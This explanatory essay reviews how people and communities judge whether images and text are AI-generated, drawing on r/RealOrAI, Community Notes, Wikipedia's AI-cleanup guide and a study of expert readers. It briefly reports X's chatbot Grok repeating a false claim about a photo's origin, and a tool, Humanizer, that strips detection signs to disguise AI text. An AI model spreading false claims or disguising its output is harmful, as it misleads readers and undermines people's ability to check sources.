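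Artists have complained of the same suspicion. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) reports that in Reddit art forums, posts whose creators said they had used AI became rarer over time, while accusations of AI use were more persistent. In *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI*, Revoy (2026) collected dozens of comments from Reddit, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook that call Revoy's hand-made comics AI. Revoy shares time-lapse recordings of the work, but says the accusations are "getting stronger". This shows that even a record of the drawing process doesn't always stop such accusations, though one artist's collection can't show how common they are.

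The people Li and colleagues tested on everyday images erred in the opposite direction from the forum, toward trusting images. They correctly accepted 80% of the real ones but caught only 58% of the AI ones. Members of r/RealOrAI have chosen to spend time looking for fakes, so the forum's trend may not hold for people who haven't.

### The reasons members give

Elmas also studied why members reached their verdicts by searching HELP and GUESS posts for comments that gave a verdict followed by a word such as "because" or "since". Removing general chat left 10,745 comments, of which 53% concluded that the item was AI and 36% that it was real. The rest were undecided or attributed it to something else, such as Photoshop.

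Language models then sorted the comments by the kind of cue they used, and many comments used more than one. Since February 2026 the bot has also published a short summary of the arguments in each thread, and Elmas sorted 821 of these summaries in the same way.

| Cue | Share of comments | Comments with this cue that concluded "AI" | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concrete detail that members could see or hear | 70.5% | 58.5% | 68.8% |
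| Whether the scene, or someone's reason for making it, is plausible | 20.7% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| Whether things stay the same between frames or pictures | 10.4% | 48.3% | 13.4% |
| Knowledge of AI tools and their usual faults | 8.1% | 37.8% | 11.4% |
| The commenter's own expertise in the subject | 4.4% | 34.9% | 2.8% |
| A check of where the item came from | 3.9% | 31.7% | 20.6% |

The middle column, which Elmas labels P(AI | cue), is the share of commenters using the cue who concluded "AI". It is not the probability that an item with the cue is AI-generated, and it would be the same if every one of those commenters were wrong. Before the sorting, only 685 of the reasoned comments were on posts with a known answer. Elmas doesn't report how often each cue comes up for AI items and for real ones, so the cues' value as evidence is unknown.

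This column doesn't fully support some of the paper's conclusions. Elmas suggests that people who know about AI are better at spotting false accusations, because they conclude "real" more often. But the category includes arguments such as "this picture is older than Stable Diffusion", which can only support "real". People who claim expertise also mostly say "real", but nobody checked whether they were right. Film grain and other natural imperfections have the lowest figure, 11%, because the sorting instructions reserved that category for arguments that an item is authentic.

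Among the comments that named a concrete detail, 26% mentioned rendering faults such as blur or waxy surfaces, 22% mentioned objects or settings that looked wrong, and only 13% mentioned bodies and faces. In the 2024 website experiment, 61% of comments were about anatomy, but every picture in that experiment contained a person, while forum members also judge animals, landscapes and videos. Members may also have learned that hands are no longer much help, although this can't be confirmed from the figures.

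The sorting is more reliable for source checks than for arguments from plausibility. Two people labelled 150 comments so that Elmas could check the language models against them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two people scored 0.76 on source checks but only 0.31 on arguments from plausibility. With that much disagreement about what counts as a plausibility argument, the 20.7% is only a rough figure.

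### Why so few people check the source

One reason Elmas gives for so few comments mentioning a source is that looking for an earlier copy of a picture takes more effort than commenting on a hand. Another is that GUESS posts are a game, and looking up the answer can feel like cheating. But only about an eighth of the posts in this period were GUESS posts, so the game can explain only a small part of the low number.

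The way Elmas collected the comments probably explains more. A member who finds the original may just post the link without writing "because", and the search would have missed that comment. Others also have little reason to repeat a link that someone has already posted. So somebody probably checked the source in well over 3.9% of threads.

Source checks appear in 3.9% of reasoned comments but 20.6% of thread summaries. Elmas calls this amplification and argues that the community filters out weak evidence and keeps the strong. But a summary covers a whole thread. If each reasoned comment had a 3.9% chance of containing a source check, about 21% of threads with six such comments would contain at least one. The share in summaries could therefore reach 20.6% even if source checks got no extra weight.

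Source checks still seem to appear in the summaries more often than other arguments do. By the same arithmetic, three quarters of those threads would contain an argument from plausibility, yet only 23% of summaries mention one. However, a language model wrote the summaries, so this may reflect how it selects material and not what persuaded the members.

### When pooling helps

Elmas also treated each comment that gave a reason on a GUESS post as a vote. Individually, these comments were right 66% of the time. The published rates imply that they called about 78% of AI items and 45% of real items AI. The bot's score for the whole thread caught a similar share of AI items but wrongly flagged about 33% of real ones. Pooling therefore reduced false accusations, though part of the improvement may come from also counting members who said "real" without giving a reason.

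Counting only the votes in comments that gave reasons produced uneven results. The counts below are again calculated from the published rates and exclude tied votes.

| Reasoned comments on the post | Posts | AI items called AI | Real items called AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 18 of 29 | 21 of 63 | 65% |
| 2 | 26 | 10 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 65% |
| 3 | 20 | 4 of 6 | 9 of 14 | 45% |
| 4 or more | 27 | 13 of 14 | 3 of 13 | 85% |

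Elmas concludes that pooling judgments works once enough people give reasons. That may be true, but the groups of posts are very small. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 66% with three comments and from 67% to 94% with four or more. One more voter would not by itself make a bad method good. Posts that attract many reasoned comments may simply have more visible evidence. The posts with three comments were also mostly real, which lowers the accuracy of a crowd that leans towards "AI".

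*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) explains that a majority vote is more accurate than its individual voters if each of them does better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. If commenters who are each right 66% of the time made independent errors, a majority of three would be right 73% of the time and a majority of 15 about 90% of the time. The forum's threads average about 36 comments, replies included, but the forum is right only 72% of the time, so its members' errors must overlap a great deal.

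They overlap because some real pictures look fake to most people. Suppose that 67 of 100 real pictures are ordinary, and each member has a 30% chance of calling any one of them AI. The other 33 look odd, perhaps because of strange light or a smeared sign, and each member has a 75% chance of calling any one of them AI. These figures are invented, but they reproduce the forum's rates.

| Number of voters | Real pictures that the majority calls AI |
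|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 15 | 36% |
| Very many | 33% |

Adding voters corrects mistakes on ordinary pictures, because only a minority makes them. On the odd pictures the majority is wrong, so adding voters makes a wrong verdict more likely. The false positive rate can't fall below 33%, however many people vote, unless someone contributes evidence that changes the others' minds.

### Shared mistakes outside the forum

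In May 2026 an anonymous artist on X posted part of a real Monet water-lily painting from around 1915 with the platform's "Made with AI" label. The artist claimed to have generated it and asked what made it inferior to a real Monet. Many people found faults, including an "incoherent muddle of inconsistently saturated greens" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting*). The replies show how easily people find supporting detail once they believe something is AI, but they don't show what share of viewers the label fooled, because the question invited criticism.

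Two people with relevant knowledge disagreed. An oil painter defended the picture's depth and called it a credible Monet. An art historian recognised the brushwork of Monet's late paintings and said it was a detail from a real one. Counting the replies would have given those two no more weight than anyone else.

People also mistake news photographs for AI images. In July 2026 the office of US senator Mitch McConnell released a picture of him recovering in a rehabilitation facility with a newspaper in one hand. *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* (McCullough, 2026) reports that users on X took the blurred newsprint as evidence of AI. Two forensic experts found no sign of AI generation, and one of them, Matthew Stamm, explained that distance, viewing angle and the compression in ordinary cameras blur small text.

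Other users claimed that the picture dated from 2023, and X's chatbot Grok repeated the claim. McCullough found no trace of the picture online before its release. So a false claim about a source can spread through a discussion just as a true one does, a risk Elmas also raises about the bot's summaries. In March 2026 the fact-checking site PolitiFact reported a similar case, in which an account on X wrongly dismissed a photojournalist's picture of a huge crowd in Tehran, published by the New York Times, as AI-generated.

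### Talking and voting

Members of r/RealOrAI can read earlier comments before they write their own, so a confident first verdict may sway the rest. Elmas didn't measure this effect but plans to compare first comments with later ones. *The hybrid confirmation tree* cites research in which social influence made shared errors worse. However, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews studies in which short discussions made collective answers more accurate, even in small groups.

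These findings are compatible if the result depends on what people contribute to the discussion. A member who links to the original photograph gives the others new evidence, while one who agrees that the hands look odd adds a vote but hardly any information, especially after reading other comments about the hands.

Contributors to X's Community Notes write notes on misleading posts, usually with a link to evidence, and X displays a note once raters with differing political views agree that it is helpful. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) analysed about 66,000 notes on posts with images. The first note typically came after 11.7 hours for AI-generated images and 9.4 hours for real images with misleading captions. Raters reached agreement on about 30% of the posts with AI images and 28% of those with miscaptioned ones.

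The researchers say that raters agree more readily about AI content, but most of this effect comes from videos, and the difference for images is small. Raters can also agree on a note that is wrong. The researchers labelled each image mainly from what the notes said about it, so the data can't show how often the notes were wrong.

Many notes cite a chatbot as evidence. About 9% of the notes on AI images name a particular AI model or tool, most often Grok, and some link directly to its answer. When Chrysidis and colleagues tested a version of Grok on images from these posts, it labeled 52% of the AI images and 21% of the real ones as AI. When Grok labels an image as AI, the odds that it is AI therefore rise by a factor of only about 2.5. The true factor may be lower, because some of the notes used to label the images may have relied on Grok.

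Asking a second chatbot adds less evidence than it seems to, because the models tested on images of damaged goods tended to make the same errors. If ten contributors each consult a chatbot, their answers may amount to little more than one opinion.

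## Wikipedia editors' list of signs of AI writing

Wikipedia's volunteer editors also judge suspicious material together, mostly text, and have written down what they look for. 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* reports that a few editors founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 after noticing unnatural writing that showed clear signs of AI. The project's members keep a page called "Wikipedia:Signs of AI writing", the fullest public catalogue of its kind. As of spring 2026, it describes about 45 signs, most of them with passages from real articles and drafts, and five more that newer models have largely stopped producing.

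The page is advice, not Wikipedia policy. Its editors present the signs as observations and as symptoms of worse problems, such as invented facts. They warn that cleaning up only the bold type and flowery adjectives may leave false statements in place and make them harder to find.

### Signs of style

For each main sign, the table gives an invented example about an imaginary clock museum and a kind of human writing that shares the sign.

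| Sign | Invented example | People who also write this way |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated importance | "The museum opened in 1987, marking a pivotal moment in the region's cultural life." | Speechwriters |
| Trailing comment on significance | "It owns 340 clocks, highlighting its commitment to craftsmanship." | Press officers |
| Vague attribution | "Experts regard the collection as highly significant." | Students, hurried journalists |
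| Stress on media coverage | "The museum has been featured in national media outlets." | Publicists |
| Promotional tone | "Nestled in the heart of the old town, the museum boasts a vibrant collection." | Travel writers, estate agents |
| Formula about challenges | "Despite its success, the museum faces several challenges." | Students ending an essay |
| Group of three | "Visitors will discover history, beauty and wonder." | Advertisers |
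| "Not only X but Y" | "A clock is not only a machine but also a story." | Columnists |
| Avoiding "is" and "has" | "The building serves as the museum's home and features two galleries." | Guidebook writers |
| Swapped synonyms | "The museum", then "the institution", then "the cultural venue" | Pupils taught never to repeat a word |
| Favoured words | "The intricate mechanisms showcase enduring skill." | Academics |
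| Dashes | "The museum has one aim — keeping time alive." | Journalists, novelists |
| Headings and bold type | "Rich History And Lasting Legacy", above a paragraph with its key phrases in bold | Marketers, makers of slides |

Any one of these proves very little. The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026) compares calling a text AI-generated because it contains "delve" to attributing one to Jane Austen because it contains "imprudence". The guide's editors agree that one or two words that AI favours may be a coincidence, but they count the presence of many in a recent edit among the strongest signs, because such words tend to appear together in AI text.

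Words common in AI writing are not independent cues, because some people like a style full of them. Wikipedia's house style discourages such prose, so a cluster of these words is probably stronger evidence of AI writing there than in travel writing.

The guide also lists signs that don't work, including perfect grammar, formal vocabulary, prose that seems bland or robotic, a mix of casual and formal language, and missing sources. Editors have marked more than 570,000 articles as needing citations, but most of them were written before chatbots were in wide use, and current chatbots supply plenty of citations.

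### Filler prose

Readers of blog posts probably meet filler more than any other fault of this kind. Filler consists of sentences that a reader could cut without losing a fact. The guide has no entry under that name, but the claims of importance, the trailing comments and the formula about challenges are all varieties of it. An invented post on repairing a garden wall might begin like this:

> Garden walls play a vital role in defining outdoor spaces, serving as both a practical boundary and a timeless design feature. Over time, however, exposure to the elements can take its toll, highlighting the importance of regular maintenance. Rake out crumbling mortar to a depth of about 20 mm before you replace it. Experts agree that a well-maintained wall not only enhances kerb appeal but also adds lasting value to your home. By taking a proactive approach, homeowners can ensure their walls remain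 strong, safe and beautiful for years to come.

Only the sentence about mortar would help somebody with a crumbling wall. Cutting the other four would reduce the 91 words to 15 without losing anything useful. Filler can also be found by changing the subject to garden fences, since those four sentences would need no other change but the one about mortar would no longer make sense.

The same thing happens in encyclopedia articles. In one of the guide's real examples, a sentence gives the census population of Douera, a town in Algeria, and then adds that this creates "a lively community within its borders". A reader can check the population figure, but the comment could be made about any town.

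Some filler contains a claim that is easy to overlook. "Experts agree," for example, implies that someone checked what experts think. When a chatbot finds nothing about a person's private life, it often writes that the person keeps personal details private. The guide's editors treat this as speculation, because a lack of sources doesn't show that the person is secretive, and the claim may be false.

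People padded their writing long before chatbots existed. Marketing firms commissioned long articles to attract visitors from search engines, and students had word counts to reach. Filler is therefore weak evidence that a post on a commercial blog is AI-generated. If half the posts there were AI-generated, and 80% of those were padded compared with 50% of the human-written ones, a padded post would have a 62% chance of being AI-generated. Padding is a much better reason to stop reading, because a padded post is equally unhelpful whoever wrote it.

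### Why models write this way

Because a language model favours probable words, it tends to write statements that would fit many subjects. Wikipedia's editors call this regression to the mean. In their example, a model might describe the inventor of the first train-coupling device as "a revolutionary titan of industry", which is grander but less informative. Such praise is more probable because the web contains a lot of praise for famous people and very little about train couplings.

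Short requests probably make this worse. Someone who asks for 800 words about a small building firm may supply only its name, town and opening year. Unless the model can find more by searching, the rest must be either true of almost any building firm or made up.

Later training may strengthen the habit. Developers adjust chatbots using people's ratings of their answers, much as they adjust image generators using people's choices between pictures. Hurried raters may prefer an answer that looks thorough and sounds positive to a plainer one with the same facts. Developers publish little about these ratings, so it is unclear how much of the style the ratings explain, but Dolezal and colleagues' measurements do confirm the positive tone.

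The formatting has a more obvious cause. Chatbot apps display text written in Markdown, a notation in which asterisks produce bold type and hash signs produce headings, and developers often instruct their models to use it. The guide quotes one such instruction, which Anthropic gave a Claude model in 2024. The editors also trace the heavy use of bold type to training material such as sales pitches, slide decks and software manuals.

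Models from different companies share part of this style but not all of it. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared text from eight models with human writing in five subject areas. Most of the consistent difference came from AI-generated text having higher entropy (roughly, how unpredictable a text's mix of elements is) and higher lexical diversity (the variety of its vocabulary). Most other features depended heavily on the model and the subject, which is a good reason to distrust any fixed list of words.

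The higher lexical diversity fits the guide's observation that chatbots keep swapping in synonyms. The editors attribute this to a repetition penalty, a setting that makes a word less likely once the model has used it. That is possible, but companies rarely disclose whether their chatbots use one.

Shan and colleagues found a different pattern when a model only edited human writing. The edited text had a slightly more varied vocabulary than the original but lower entropy, and the measures were much less effective at separating it from unedited human text. A reader who knows the signs of generated prose may therefore not notice that a chatbot has edited a human draft.

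### How the favoured words have changed

The best-known words on the list are out of date. Studies that the guide cites found that ChatGPT overused "delve" in 2023 and early 2024, then used it less later in 2024 and far less in 2025. The editors therefore list the favoured words by period.

| Period | Typical model | Words listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | GPT-4 | 19 | delve, tapestry, testament, intricate, meticulous |
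| Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o | 12 | align with, fostering, showcasing, vibrant |
| Mid-2025 onwards | GPT-5 | 4 | emphasizing, enhance, highlighting, showcasing |

Only "emphasizing" appears in all three lists. The lists get shorter over time, probably because newer models overuse fewer individual words, although editors have also had less time to study them. For the newest period, the guide adds phrases about media coverage, such as "independent coverage" and "profiled in". These are harder to search for because human publicists use them too.

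A study cited in the guide found that the words "is" and "are" became over 10% less common in academic papers in 2023, after years with little change. When GPT-3.5 revised sentences from 10,000 abstracts for the same study, the two words also became rarer. Chatbots therefore probably caused part of the drop, though the revision test shows only that they could have.

Developers also remove their models' notorious writing habits. OpenAI made GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, better at avoiding em dashes when asked. But Pew still counted more em dashes on English-language web pages in January 2026 than three years earlier, perhaps because people use many different models and older pages stay online.

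Human writers adapt as well. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), who studied how people explain their suspicions of AI, report in *Contextuality and Contradictions* that they became nervous about every em dash and list of three while writing the paper. Other people use the guide to disguise AI text. Humanizer, a free add-on for AI agents, turns the guide's signs into a numbered list of patterns to remove. By November 2026, it had more than 63,400 stars (users' bookmarks) on the software site GitHub.

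These changes make both the presence and the absence of a sign weaker evidence. Once developers and disguise tools have made a phrase as rare in AI posts as in human ones, checking for it no longer helps tell them apart.

### Chatbot leftovers and invented references

Some signs are close to proof because people almost never produce them by accident. The simplest is text a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "I hope this helps" at the end of an article. An article about a mental health centre in Illinois mentioned "my last knowledge update in January 2022", the date the chatbot's information ended. A letter of complaint to Wikipedia referred to "[Entertainer's Name]", a blank the sender had forgotten to fill in.

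When a user copies an answer from ChatGPT, the links to its sources sometimes turn into strings of code words and numbers, which Wikipedia editors first noticed in February 2025. Some citations contain a leftover instruction to insert a web address, or a date with the letter X in place of the month and day.

Even traces left by a chatbot may show only that somebody consulted it. For example, ChatGPT often adds a tracking tag containing its name to the links it supplies. The guide's editors consider the tag definitive proof that ChatGPT was involved, but a person may have written the article and used ChatGPT only to find a source.

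References to works that don't exist are the other strong sign. The guide shows a ChatGPT answer about Ohm's law that cites a 1967 paper by C. L. Fortescue, who had died more than 30 years earlier. The reference's DOI (a permanent code that identifies a scholarly article) leads to a different paper. An editor can discover this in a few seconds by following the DOI, without knowing anything about electricity.

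A book reference can be checked through its ISBN, the number that identifies the book. The last digit of a modern 13-digit ISBN is chosen so that multiplying the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adding the results gives a total divisible by 10. An ISBN that fails this test is certainly wrong, though a person may have mistyped it. Passing is only weak evidence that the ISBN is real, because one in ten random numbers would pass. One draft quoted in the guide cites a book whose ISBN has 14 digits, including a countdown from 9 to 1.

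Broken or irrelevant citations can have innocent explanations too. Links stop working over time, so a broken link is stronger evidence of AI writing if the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages, never saved the page. From 2018 to 2023, a confusing feature of Wikipedia's editing software led people to insert irrelevant medical references, such as a paper about rat livers in a list of Disney television films. The guide's editors suggest asking the contributor what happened, since someone who made a typing error can usually supply the right link.

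Fabricated references may be becoming less common as more chatbots search the web, but a real source may not support the sentence that cites it. AI-written paragraphs in an article about the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real but off-topic works in German and French, and the French one was about a different species. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026) describes the case in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, an account of the cleanup project's work.

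Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) reports the same weakness in student work. Sage Ross, technology chief of the non-profit, which helps university students write Wikipedia articles, says that AI "usually completely breaks down" when linking a particular claim to a particular source. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history, has found some failure of this kind in every student text that Pangram flagged. But he describes only flagged texts, and a determined reader would find unsupported sentences in many human essays too. A mismatched source is therefore a better reason to remove a sentence than to conclude that AI wrote it.

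### How a suspicion becomes a deletion

Editors who suspect an article is AI-generated start by checking whether the source for a doubtful sentence supports it. They can then look up who added the sentence and what else that person has written. They may ask the person directly, or take the case to a public noticeboard where other volunteers examine it. Much of this evidence is in Wikipedia's public editing history.

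Volunteers normally discuss a proposed deletion for about a week, but a chatbot can produce an article in a minute. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* quotes one reviewer who complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". In August 2025 editors therefore adopted a rule, known as G15, that lets an administrator delete some AI-generated articles without a discussion (404 Media, *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*).

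According to 林, G15 applies to pages with strong signs of machine generation, such as leftover chatbot replies, abnormal technical codes, or references that don't exist or make no sense. The person proposing deletion must first rule out innocent causes such as typing errors and dead links, and a single faulty reference isn't enough. The guide's other signs aren't enough on their own, and neither is a detector's score, however high. The page's creator can object before the deletion and ask for a review afterwards.

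In March 2026 editors barred the use of language models to generate or rewrite article text, with two exceptions. Contributors may use a model to lightly copyedit their own writing or, under a separate guideline, to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. In both cases a person has to check the result.

Translation can go badly wrong without those checks. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes how contractors for an organisation called OKA pasted articles into popular chatbots to translate them. OKA's instructions told the contractors to check a chatbot's suggestions before changing any content, but the written rule alone was not enough to prevent errors.

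Editors also need more than style to penalise somebody for using AI, so an article with no chatbot leftovers and genuine references may break the ban without anyone being able to show it. Editors can still remove its false or unsupported sentences, because Wikipedia's rules on sources apply to every writer.

Since 24 September 2026 the English Wikipedia has also checked for AI text as people add it. When someone pastes a long enough passage into the visual editor, the software looks for hidden information showing that the text came from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. It then asks the person to remove the passage or give a reason for keeping it. The check ignores style, so it can't mistake a person with a florid style for a chatbot, but it misses AI text that reaches the editor without the hidden information.

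### What editors cite when they flag a page

Editors who suspect that an article contains AI-generated text can tag it with a warning banner and state their reason. Morgenstern and colleagues collected all 11,882 such tags placed between October 2024 and September 2026, on 11,780 pages. The tags came from 797 editors, but the three most active placed about 70% of them. Only 6,046 tags included a reason.

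The researchers sorted the reasons into 467 kinds. Nearly half of the kinds (212) occurred only once, yet these made up just over 1% of all the uses, so most editors were drawing on the same familiar signs. Citing the guide narrowed their wording further. When the number of words in the reasons doubled, the number of different words grew by about 52% among reasons that didn't cite the guide and about 36% among those that did. (These percentages come from Heaps' law, an empirical formula in which vocabulary grows as a power of text length. The fitted powers were 0.60 and 0.44.)

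Editors also give less detailed reasons than they used to. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of reasons that named a feature of the text fell from roughly 80% to under 20%. By July, most reasons referred to the noticeboard instead, often with only a link. The most active editors made this change first, and others followed about two months later.

A link to the noticeboard could be better evidence than a remark about vocabulary if volunteers there have examined the contributor's other work. But the link alone doesn't show whether they have done so or whether one person's guess has spread to dozens of pages.

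Nobody knows how many of the 11,882 tags were wrong, because Morgenstern and colleagues studied the reasons for the tags and deliberately did not assess whether the tags were accurate. The tags also don't show how many pages were later deleted. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* gives a rule of thumb that heavy users of language models judge articles correctly about 90% of the time, so one who tags ten pages has probably accused one editor falsely.

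That rule of thumb holds only when about half of the articles an editor examines are AI-generated. Wiki Education's review *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Pangram flagged 178 (6%) of 3,078 new articles from the organization's courses since 2022. If 6% of articles were AI-generated and editors judged both AI-generated and human-written articles correctly 90% of the time, about six in ten tags would be wrong. Editors usually examine pages that already look suspicious, so the real share of wrong tags should be lower, but it could easily be higher than one in ten.

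Pangram itself seems to make few false accusations on this material. It flagged none of the student work written before ChatGPT appeared.

### Which signs carry over to blogs

The guide's editors warn that some of its signs may not apply outside Wikipedia. The October 2025 version, quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025), gives punctuation and formatting as particular examples. These stand out on Wikipedia because the site has its own conventions, but they are mostly ordinary on a blog.

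| Sign | On Wikipedia | On a blog |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional tone, inflated importance | Breaks the rule on neutrality | Normal in marketing; weak |
| Capitalised headings, bold type, bulleted lists | Against house style | Common in human posts; almost worthless |
| Curly quotation marks | Unusual, though word processors produce them | Worthless |
| Visible Markdown symbols | Suspicious, though programmers use Markdown too | Less common, because much blogging software converts them |
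| Em dashes | More useful in discussions than in articles | Weak, and weaker still in polished writing |
| Filler and vague attribution | Fairly useful | Weak evidence of AI, but a good reason to doubt the post |
| Leftover chatbot replies and unfilled blanks | Close to proof | Close to proof, unless the writer is quoting them |
| Invented references | Close to proof once typing errors are ruled out | The same, but many posts cite nothing |

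Even when a blog post has no footnotes, readers can check any study it names, expert it quotes or page it links to. If no university lists a quoted professor, the quotation is as suspicious as a false ISBN.

Readers in different settings can take opposite qualities as signs of AI. Morgenstern and colleagues asked 74 people, mainly school and university students in Vermont, what makes writing seem AI-generated. The students often mentioned a lack of emotion or opinion, with answers such as "super neutral" and "soulless", while Wikipedia's editors complained of text that was "too enthusiastic". The researchers attribute the difference to expectations. People expect friends to care about a conversation and an encyclopedia to be impartial, and they suspect AI when the tone doesn't suit the setting.

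The sample was small and the students were describing AI writing in general, so their answers don't show what they would notice in a real post. They also disagreed, with some saying that AI text was full of errors and others that it had none. Morgenstern and colleagues say firmly that nobody should use the signs they collected as a detector.

The most useful comparison for a blog post is with the author's other writing. The guide lists a sudden change of style as a sign, such as flawless formal prose from somebody whose other messages are casual and full of mistakes, or a complete switch from Indian to American spelling. Posts from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 make a good baseline, because the guide's editors consider AI use safely ruled out for anything older. Bloggers can change the date shown on a post, so a copy the Internet Archive saved before ChatGPT's release is better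 evidence of its age.

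## Readers who caught almost every AI-written article

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested whether nine readers could tell AI-written newspaper and magazine articles from human ones. Five usually could, and a majority vote among those five was wrong about only one of 300 articles. The other four did no better than chance. Wikipedia's editors know many signs of AI writing, but nobody has counted how often their suspicions are right.

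### The test

The researchers took 150 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, including the Associated Press, National Geographic and the New York Times. For each one, they gave a language model the title, subtitle, approximate length and publication name, and asked it to write an article. Each human article had an AI counterpart on the same subject, so readers couldn't tell them apart by topic. Readers didn't see the titles, which would have revealed the pairs.

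The readers judged five rounds of 60 articles, half of them AI-generated. GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the second, and o1-pro, OpenAI's newest model at the time, in the fourth. In the third and fifth rounds, the researchers disguised the AI articles. The disguised articles fooled some readers and several detectors, but the readers' majority vote still identified all of them.

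For every article, readers chose "human" or "AI", rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the words that influenced them and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice. They never learned which answers were right.

### Who the experts were

The researchers began with five freelancers, who judged the first 60 articles. Four had little or no experience using language models for writing. They labeled 57% of the AI articles as AI-generated, but also 52% of the human-written ones. The fifth, a freelance editor who used ChatGPT every day, got almost everything right.

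To find more people like the editor, the researchers tested ten freelancers who often used language models and had a background in editing or writing. The test used five articles that most of the original group had got wrong. Five of the ten judged at least four of these correctly, and four of those five went on to judge at least 90% of the whole first round correctly. These four joined the editor as the "experts".

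In the first round, the experts caught 92.7% of the AI articles on average and mislabeled 4% of the human ones as AI. (The paper's text gives 3.3%, which matches the five individual scores.) These figures overstate the experts' accuracy, because people qualified as experts by doing well on those same articles. In the later rounds, which are a fairer test, the same five people caught about 85% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 6% of the human ones. That gives a d′ of roughly 2.6, compared with 0.1 for the novices.

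| Expert | GPT-4o articles caught | Claude articles caught | o1-pro articles caught | AI articles missed, all rounds | Human articles called AI, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 97% | 5 of 150 | 10 of 150 |
| 2 | 97% | 80% | 90% | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 17% | 61 | 3 |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 10 | 2 |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 97% | 1 | 0 |

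The screening also weakens the claim in the paper's title. Six of the ten frequent users failed to qualify, so using ChatGPT a lot doesn't guarantee this skill. Working with words isn't enough either, since the four novices included a writer, a copywriter who also tutored, and someone who did transcription and editing. The fourth used language models daily, but not for writing. The skill probably comes from reading a lot of AI prose closely, as an editor would, though nine people are too few to establish that.

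### Why the vote did better than its members

The five experts mistook human articles for AI-written ones 42 times in total, but no three of them made this mistake on the same article, so their majority vote never mislabeled a human article. With only 150 human articles in the test, the majority vote's actual false positive rate could still be as high as 2%.

The voters on r/RealOrAI gained much less from pooling their votes, because most of them misjudged the same odd-looking pictures. The experts worked alone and relied on different clues. Only expert 1 noticed the names of the people quoted, although 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles included somebody called Emily or Sarah. Experts 2 and 3 paid attention to grammar and to examples in threes. Expert 4 looked for specific detail and a reason for the article to exist, and expert 5 asked whether the quotations sounded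 like speech.

The one AI article that the majority missed was written by o1-pro, about the search for a hidden planet in the solar system. The three experts who relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure found too little evidence to flag it. The article has at least eight em dashes and quotes an astronomer as saying, "This isn't just another telescope—it's a new way of doing astronomy," a formula many readers would now recognise. It also attributes its quotations to real, named astronomers, so a reader could have searched for the quotations.

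### The clues in their explanations

The researchers had GPT-4o sort the experts' 1,500 explanations by the kind of clue they mentioned. Most explanations mentioned several.

| Clue | Share of explanations | What suggested AI | What suggested a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial" | Unexpected choices, such as "musky" for food |
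| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only… but also", examples in threes | Sentences of varied length, some of them choppy |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Perfect grammar, no dashes or ellipses | Small errors, varied punctuation |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe, humourless writing | Surprising comparisons, jokes |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Formal speakers who all sound alike | Short snippets worked into the text |
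| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation, irrelevant detail | Plain wording that moves the article along |

The percentages count right and wrong answers together, and they don't show how often each clue occurs in AI and human articles. Vocabulary was the most common clue, but it also came up in 31% of the explanations for mistaking a human article for AI, typically because a journalist had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial". Expert 2 relied on vocabulary more than the others and had never used Claude. In the Claude round, this expert missed a fifth of the AI articles and mistook 30% of the human ones for AI.

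With o1-pro's articles, the experts more often looked for signs of a human writer. They noted, for example, that journalists readily repeat "says", whereas AI articles tend to switch between words such as "notes" and "explains". The analysts' lesson on images also taught people to look for signs that an image is real as well as signs that it is AI-generated.

### What the novices misread

The novices often noticed the same features as the experts but drew the wrong conclusions from them. They took any fancy or uncommon word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words models overuse. They thought people were more likely than models to write grammatical sentences, when the opposite is true. They also took neutral writing as a sign of AI, which is a poor rule for news articles because journalists aim to be neutral. Even so, their average confidence rating was 4.03 out of 5, not far below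 the experts' 4.39.

The novices seem to have done better on stories from a Reddit writing forum, where slang and capital letters helped them recognise many human authors. They caught 62.5% of the AI stories. The published table lists their false positive rates on the human stories as 77% to 80%, but this contradicts the researchers' account, and the column probably shows the share of human stories judged correctly. If so, the novices were right about roughly 70% of all the stories. Casual blog posts may also be easier to recognise as human than edited journalism.

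Expert 3 made a different mistake, treating contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer. This didn't matter while the AI articles were formal, but o1-pro wrote more casually, and Expert 3 caught only five of its 60 articles over two rounds. Two thirds of this expert's explanations for the undisguised o1-pro articles mentioned formality, compared with none in the second and third rounds.

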